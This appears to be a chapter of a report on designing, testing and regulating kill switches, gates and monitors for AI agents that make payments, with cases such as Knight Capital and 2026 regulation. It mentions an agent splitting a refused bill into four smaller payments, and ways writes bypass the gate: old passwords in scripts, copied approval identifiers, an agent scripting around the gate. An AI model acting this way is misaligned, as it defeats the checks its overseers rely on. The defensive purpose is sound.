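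The company can release the agent once it knows the cause, has fixed it, and has tested the agent on the invoices that went wrong. The agent should start with new credentials and a new run. Resuming the old run could repeat its actions, as happened in the Atomix tests when checkpoint replay sent emails again. For the first few days, a clerk could approve every payment above a low limit. If nobody can find the cause, the company should retire the agent, since it can't tell whether the fault will return.

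### How many writes get through

The agent keeps working after a switch fires until the block takes effect. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch with a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) multiplies this delay by the agent's rate of action to get an incident's minimum cost. For example, if an agent makes 50 calls a second at five cents each, every second of delay costs $2.50.

An agent that makes 20 ledger writes a second will commit 20 × 3 = 60 more if blocking it takes three seconds. One second might pass before the switch next evaluates its rules, and two more before every copy of the gate has updated its list of blocked agents.

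| How the gate treats the writes | Proposed in three seconds | Committed in three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| It logs them all | 60 | 60 |
| It logs a quarter and holds the rest | 60 | 15 |
| It holds them all | 60 | 0 |

The last figure is zero only if the held writes are still pending when the block takes effect. A monitor that clears most payments in a fraction of a second would release many of them before then. To prevent this, the company could keep every approved payment pending for at least ten minutes. The delay wouldn't make an invoice due next week late, and the company could still cancel about 40 recent payments when it quarantines the agent.

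The writes that commit before the switch fires count as well:

total committed = writes before the trigger + rate × delay

The payments agent makes about four payments a minute, so a three-second delay lets through an average of only 0.2 payments, and a faster switch would gain almost nothing. However, if the switch waits until five wrong payments have gone out, the company loses about $10,000 before the delay begins, at the earlier average of $2,000 each. Slow agents therefore need a more sensitive trigger, and fast agents need both that and a shorter delay. If an agent makes 20 writes a second and a person takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert, 18,000 writes go through in that time.

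### Redpanda's kill switch

In August 2026 Redpanda announced that a kill switch for AI agents was "coming soon". By late October, its *Control & Govern* (2026) listed the switch among the product's controls.

The switch works at Redpanda's gateway. It cuts an agent off from its models, other agents, and the servers that provide its tools, until someone releases the agent. A person can trigger the switch by hand. The company can also write a policy that triggers it in response to a spike in signals from the gateway's text filters, called guardrails, or from data policies, which restrict what an agent's tools can return or accept.

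According to Redpanda's documentation, the gateway enforces guardrails, budgets and access policies on every call they cover, but evaluates kill switch policies over time windows. If a kill switch policy fires after five signals in a minute, for example, the agent must already have made several suspicious calls. A guardrail, budget or access policy might have blocked the first of them, but the kill switch couldn't have, because the signals hadn't yet reached the threshold.

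The policy also depends on signals from those other rules, so a $42,000 payment that breaks none of them adds nothing to the count. The company therefore still needs a gate that examines each payment.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* gives specific thresholds for a similar control, meant for loops in which the same record keeps starting the same agent at the customer's expense. The default thresholds are five starts per record in 24 hours and 25 records over that limit. If both must be met, the agent will have started at least 125 times before the switch is triggered. That may be reasonable when the harm is wasted computing, but it would be far too late for payments.

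Redpanda (2026) argues in *Agentic kill switch is a database problem* that a company should build the record of its agents' actions before it builds the kill switch. A program can then grade the agents' behaviour continuously and publish its verdicts to a stream that triggers the switch. Redpanda says this requires a database that can combine agents' identities, tool use and history in real time. Redpanda sells such a database. Its argument applies mainly to automatic triggers. A manual switch is useful from the first day if someone knows when to use it.

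Software that detects problems may also rely on a person to stop the agent. In MuleSoft's product, one policy detects suspicious behaviour and a separate one blocks agents that the customer has quarantined. The detection policy detects nothing until the customer adds rules. After raising an alert, it waits an hour by default before repeating it for the same agent, problem and verdict. If the person on duty missed the first alert, the payments agent could propose another 250 payments before the second.

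Redpanda also lets customers run agents on their own machines. If the gateway cuts off one of these agents, a script the agent has already started could keep running, so the customer has to find the script and stop it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares and lost more than $460 million. The software involved no AI, but the incident shows what can happen when people see an automated system going wrong and have no procedure for stopping it. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

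Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on SMARS's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server, which sent one order after another without counting the shares it had already traded.

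Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

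Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so incoming orders now activated it there too, and the problem got worse.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. By the time the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Stopping the router left those positions in place, and the loss came from them.

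The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered almost immediately. It might also have triggered on ordinary days, because the account held several kinds of trade, but Knight could have tested a higher limit. The positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in less than a minute at that average rate.

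The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting all of SMARS would have interrupted a router that carried at least 1% of US share trading. Shutting down the whole router would still have been the right choice, because the staff didn't know which server was at fault.

The payments company could make Knight's mistake by switching its agent back to last month's prompt or model while the agent can still pay suppliers. That version may have worked last month, but invoices or tools may have changed since. The company should first quarantine the agent, then test the older version on copies of recent invoices.

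### What US banks were doing by November 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control of their own agents by November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* gives the fullest account. The News International's *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* credits the same findings to Reuters. The findings come from unnamed sources, and some are better supported than others.

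| What banks were doing | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Keeping test environments apart from the systems used for daily banking | Two |
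| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for the work of a stopped agent | One |

Banks were reviewing kill switches that would cover the scripts and sub-agents that keep running when someone ends only the main process. These reviews don't establish that the switches work, and Hindustan Times reported that no bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind.

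Unlike a switch, limits on time and work take effect even if nobody notices a fault. If the payments company ended every run after 100 invoices and quickly checked the results before starting the next, a fault could affect at most 100 payments before someone had a chance to see it.

### The work a stopped agent leaves behind

Banks were testing substitutes for agents that process loans, detect fraud and review possible financial crime. Stopping a loan agent mainly causes delays, but stopping a fraud-detection agent removes a safeguard. The bank must then either have a substitute that can take over immediately or hold the transactions the agent would have checked.

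The payments company can't replace its agent with clerks for long. At five minutes per invoice, 2,000 invoices a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 clerks. But if only 5% of the invoices are due within the next two days, one clerk could pay those 100 in a little over eight hours. A simple program could handle regular bills that exactly match a purchase order. A second AI agent running the same model would be a poor substitute, because it might have the same fault.

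The company should practise quarantining an agent and handling its unfinished work before it needs to. Managers who know that urgent bills will still go out have less reason to keep a suspect agent running during an investigation.

The company also needs a plan for the backlog. After a three-day quarantine, about 6,000 invoices would be waiting, less the urgent ones. If the agent processed them all on its first day back, the monitor would hold about 87, adding more than seven hours of review to the usual queue. The total could also exceed the company's daily limit and stop every payment. Spreading the backlog over five days would add about 17 holds a day, so the clerk would need just under four hours a day for the whole queue.

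## Proving that the interrupt works

The payments company is still guessing that the monitor stops 90% of wrong payments and 1% of correct ones, and that a quarantine takes effect within three seconds. A month without losses wouldn't confirm these figures, so the company has to test the monitor, the gate and the quarantine directly, and check whether any write reached the ledger without passing the gate.

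### Running the monitor silently

The safest first test is a shadow run, in which the monitor gives a verdict on every live payment but the gate does not act on the verdict. Staff keep their existing checks during the run because the monitor cannot yet stop a bad payment.

Over 20 working days the agent proposes 40,000 payments, of which about 200 are wrong. If the company's guesses are right, the monitor will flag 180 of the wrong payments and 398 of the correct ones. A clerk can check all 578 and calculate the false-stop rate.

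Missed errors are much harder to count. The monitor clears 39,422 payments, of which only 20, or about one in 2,000, are wrong. A clerk who checks 500 of them at random will most likely find no errors, and would have to check about 6,000 to find three. Suppliers' complaints and the bank statement will reveal some of the errors the clerk misses, but only weeks later.

A shadow run also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. The agent that split the Leeds printer's bill into four payments did so only after the gate had refused the full amount. After the shadow run, the company could therefore let the gate act on payments to a twentieth of its suppliers, then extend it to more. It should select whole suppliers rather than individual payments, because a supplier's daily limit has little effect if the gate enforces it on only some of that supplier's payments.

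### Inserting known errors

The company can measure the catch rate without checking thousands of payments by inserting deliberate errors. It sets up a dummy supplier whose bank account the company owns, so it keeps the money if the monitor misses an error. A test program submits the wrong payments through the agent's usual route, because the agent might read the invoice correctly and make no error. Neither the monitor nor the clerk should be able to tell the dummy supplier from a real one.

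A perfect score on a small test proves little. If the monitor catches all n inserted errors, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly m = 3/n

A monitor that catches 30 out of 30 test errors could still be missing 10% of errors. It would have to catch about 300 out of 300 to lower that figure to 1%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so 30 copies of the same misplaced decimal point count as little more than one test.

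An average can also hide a low catch rate on one kind of error. Suppose the company inserts 50 errors of each of six kinds. The monitor catches all 250 errors of the first five kinds but only 20 of the 50 invoices with the wrong supplier, so it catches 270 of 300, or 90%. If four-fifths of the agent's real errors involve the wrong supplier, then at these rates the monitor will catch only 52% of all real errors.

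The company should report the result for each kind of error separately and weight the total by how often each kind occurs. It should also hide some of the test cases from the people who write the monitor's rules. The test set will still contain only errors that somebody thought of, as do the tests of AEGIS and Cordon, so the company should add every real error that the monitor misses.

### Breaking the monitor on purpose

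The gate's behaviour when the monitor fails is easy to specify and easy to get wrong, so an engineer should cause each failure deliberately and look at what reaches the ledger. For supplier payments, the results to demand are these:

| Fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| The monitor's program ends | Every payment stays pending, and someone gets an alarm |
| The monitor answers after the time limit | The gate doesn't act on the late approval |
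| One rule produces an error | The payment waits, and the gate records which rule failed |
| The purchase-order data is a day old | The monitor holds any payment that depends on it |
| The approval shows a different amount from the payment | The gate refuses the payment |
| The monitor restarts with 250 payments waiting | Each payment gets one verdict, and no supplier is paid twice |

Testing with a slow monitor reveals more than testing with a crashed one, because developers usually plan for a crash, while a slow answer may trigger a library default that nobody on the team has checked. The engineer should also repeat the tests at the highest volume the company expects, because a gate that works at four payments a minute may run out of connections at four hundred.

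### Rehearsing a quarantine

A rehearsal with the real agent would probably look successful even if the switch were slow. The agent makes only about four payments a minute, so with a three-second delay, no payments would get through in about four rehearsals out of five. To expose such a delay, the company needs a test agent that writes to the dummy supplier 20 times a second. A three-second delay would then let about 60 entries commit after the trigger.

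Counting those entries requires a reliable order of events. If the clock on the machine that sends the quarantine command is two seconds ahead of the ledger's, 40 writes made after the command will appear to come before it. The quarantine program can avoid this by writing a marker into the ledger when it fires, so that every agent entry after the marker is counted.

The test agent should leave behind the things a real one might, such as a script on another machine and a payment scheduled for the next day. Once the quarantine is in place, the engineer tries each of the agent's old passwords and submits a delayed payment with the old generation number. All of these attempts should fail. The test should also measure how long people take to find the switch, decide to use it, and then get the urgent invoices paid without the agent, which on most days will be far longer than three seconds.

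### Four measures

These tests produce four numbers that an auditor can compare from one quarter to the next.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad writes stopped before commit | Bad writes stopped in time, divided by all bad writes attempted | 270 of 300, or 90% |
| False stops | Correct writes blocked or held, divided by all correct writes | 398 of 39,800, or 1% |
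| Added delay at the 99th percentile | The delay that 99% of writes do not exceed | 400 milliseconds |
| Writes committed after a trigger | Agent entries in the ledger after the quarantine marker | 60, at 20 writes a second |

A correct verdict that arrives after the payment service has accepted the instruction counts as a miss in the first row. Without that condition, a monitor that only reads the change feed could score 90% without stopping a single payment.

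The delay needs to be reported as a percentile because the average can be low even when some checks are too slow to meet a card purchase's deadline. If 98% of checks take 50 milliseconds and 2% take five seconds, the average is only about 150 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile is five seconds.

The measured delay should include only the automatic check. The monitor sends 29 of the 2,000 daily payments to a clerk, which is more than 1%. If the company included the clerk's time, the 99th percentile would measure how long payments wait for the clerk.

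### Matching ledger entries with gate decisions

These tests cover only writes that go through the gate. To find writes that bypass it, the company can give each gate decision an identifier and have the posting program copy that identifier into the ledger entry. Any agent entry without a valid identifier is then evidence that the write bypassed the gate.

Suppose that in one month the ledger shows 60,000 entries made by the agent, for payments and internal postings together, and the gate's log shows 59,940 approvals. At least 60 entries therefore had no approval of their own. But subtracting the totals gives only a minimum, because some approvals may never have led to an entry. The company has to match the records one by one:

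| Result of matching | Number | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, one approval | 59,900 | Normal operation |
| Approval with no entry | 40 | The posting program crashed, or someone cancelled the payment |
| Entry with no identifier | 75 | A script used an old ledger password |
| Extra entry with an identifier that another entry already uses | 25 | The posting program repeated a request |

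The true number of entries without their own approval is 100, not 60. The 40 unused approvals had hidden the other 40. The share of agent entries that the gate covered is

59,900 / 60,000 = 99.83%

An entry should count as a match only if the decision is an approval that came before the entry, and the amount and account are the same in both records. If the identifier alone were enough, an agent could copy the identifier of an approved $4,200 payment into a $42,000 one.

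What the unmatched entries have in common matters more than the percentage. If all 75 entries without an identifier came from one script, the company has found a way to write to its ledger that bypasses the interrupt. It should revoke the script's password the same day, because later entries could be for any amount.

Finding entries that were never checked requires comparing the ledger with the gate's log. The ledger lists every entry but doesn't show whether it was checked, and the gate's log lists every check but omits writes that never reached the gate. The two records must be independent, because if one program writes both, a fault in that program may leave the same gap in each.

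The match also relies on the ledger's record of who made each entry. If the agent logs in with an employee's password, its entries count as the employee's and are not included in the 60,000. The company can prevent this by requiring every entry to have either a gate decision or an employee's own approval as proof. It still has to compare the ledger with the bank statement, because a payment made on the bank's website may have no ledger entry.

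The comparison could run every few minutes instead of once a month. The company could also have the ledger reject any agent entry that doesn't refer to an unused approval, which would turn a detective control into a preventive one. The comparison should continue even with that rule in place, since an administrator can switch the rule off or exempt an old import from it.

To test the matching itself, an engineer can post a one-dollar entry directly to the ledger, using a password kept for this test, and time how long the alarm takes to go off. If it never does, the company can't conclude anything from a month with no unmatched entries.

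### What the law requires before and after a transaction

Stock-market regulators required both kinds of control long before brokers had AI agents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, a much broader law, deal with logging and human oversight.

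| Law | Before the action | During and after it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates | Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately, and review the controls at least once a year |
| Regulation 2017/589 | Apply price limits and caps on the value and volume of orders and the number of messages | Raise alerts within five seconds, be able to cancel all unexecuted orders, and reconcile trading logs with outside records |
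| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | No specific check on each action | Record events automatically, and let a person intervene in the system or halt it |

The market access rule comes closest to an in-band interrupt, since the controls must reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, with a narrow exception for some tasks it can assign to another broker, so it can't rely on a customer's trading program to check that customer's orders. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC applied this rule to Knight Capital.

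Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm's trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated trades and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange it uses, though this doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. For each order, it must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible.

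The regulation's testing rules would suit the payments company. Firms must release a new algorithm with preset limits on what it can trade and how much. Every year, they must test their systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. They must also compare their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, which is much like matching ledger entries with gate decisions. They must do this in real time if the other side supplies its records in real time.

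The AI Act's requirements are less specific. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to override its output and stop it safely with a button or similar control. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Neither article requires a gate, so an agent with a complete log and a working stop button could still send the $42,000 before anyone pressed the button.

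These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by purpose. Its list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for their life or health insurance, or help decide whom to hire or dismiss. The list would normally cover an agent that approves consumer loans, but it doesn't include paying suppliers, posting journal entries or trading shares, so the payments agent isn't high-risk. A system in a listed area can also be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

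According to the National Law Review, a law amending the Act took effect in July 2026 and delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

### What financial supervisors said in 2026

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in Sintra on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that firms probably can't count on having "a human in the loop" for everything their agents do (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks, but did not propose a rule. Her point applies to the payments company, where one clerk can review 29 payments a day but not 2,000.

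Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In the speech, she presented this as one of several ideas that joint simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank could explore, although Computer Weekly made it the headline of *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The simulations study herding, in which many agents react to the same event in the same way.

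A gate at a single firm can't prevent herding. Even if each firm's gate correctly approves a modest sale, the market may still collapse when a thousand firms sell at once. A market-wide halt would have to come from an exchange or a regulator, which can see the total. The need isn't pressing yet because, according to Breeden, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that in April the Bank rejected an accusation by Members of Parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

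In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has so far done more to describe agents than to regulate them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among the types firms are beginning to explore. It warns that agents may act beyond their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. The post creates no new requirements, but it reminds firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI. For a broker with market access, those rules include Rule 15c3-5, so an agent's order has to pass the same checks as a person's.

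FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report goes a little further. Its *GenAI* section suggests that firms consider where to put human oversight, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict what agents do. According to *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026), the report also recommends robust testing and continuous monitoring of prompts and outputs. FINRA leaves these decisions to firms and sets no figure for a catch rate or a delay.

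Singapore has the most detailed text. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published the paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it, including JPMorganChase, HSBC, Visa and Mastercard.

SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. As Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains, the system first confirms that the agent is on a register. It then compares the proposed action with the institution's rules and denies it, escalates it, executes it automatically or observes it. "Observe" lets the action proceed but flags it, much like the payments company's "allowed with logging". An append-only log records every decision.

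Institutions can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce a record before each action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's outgoing calls, according to Fintech News Singapore. With the first method, an agent that skips declaring an action leaves no record of it at the checkpoint, so the institution has even more need to match its ledger with its log.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain. MAS sets out its expectations in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026. These apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

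The oversight and risk-assessment parts of the guidelines take effect in October 2027. The parts on testing, monitoring and human control follow a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. An institution remains accountable for AI it gets from another company, so a bank can't blame its supplier for a gate that failed. More specific guidance on agents may come later, and The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what would be useful.

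### Bills to shut down whole models

American legislators have also proposed a much larger kind of stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, is about shutting down a model for everyone who uses it, whereas a gate stops one company's payment. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and that a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button".

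The sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, dated 13 July, covers any business that sells access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The business would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

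One kind of incident in the draft is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A $42,000 payment falls far below that threshold, as does a full day of the agent's errors. But the draft sets no minimum damage for some other incidents, such as an AI system subverting a monitoring mechanism. If the payments agent wrote a script to bypass the gate, the model's developer might have to report it within 15 days, even if the script paid every supplier correctly.

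Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. The House bill would require less, since each developer would only have to be able to stop its own system. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers but not for copies that other people have downloaded. The draft directs the Secretary to consider how developers release their models when deciding which systems the law covers, though.

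The payments company is too small for the bill to cover, but it could lose its agent without warning if the government ordered the developer to stop the model. Payments already in the queue would still go to the bank, and nobody at the company would have raised the generation number or frozen the pending entries. The draft also mentions moving users to an earlier version of the model, and the company's thresholds might be wrong for that version. One rehearsal a year should therefore begin with the model stopping at 10 a.m. without anyone at the company having triggered the interrupt.
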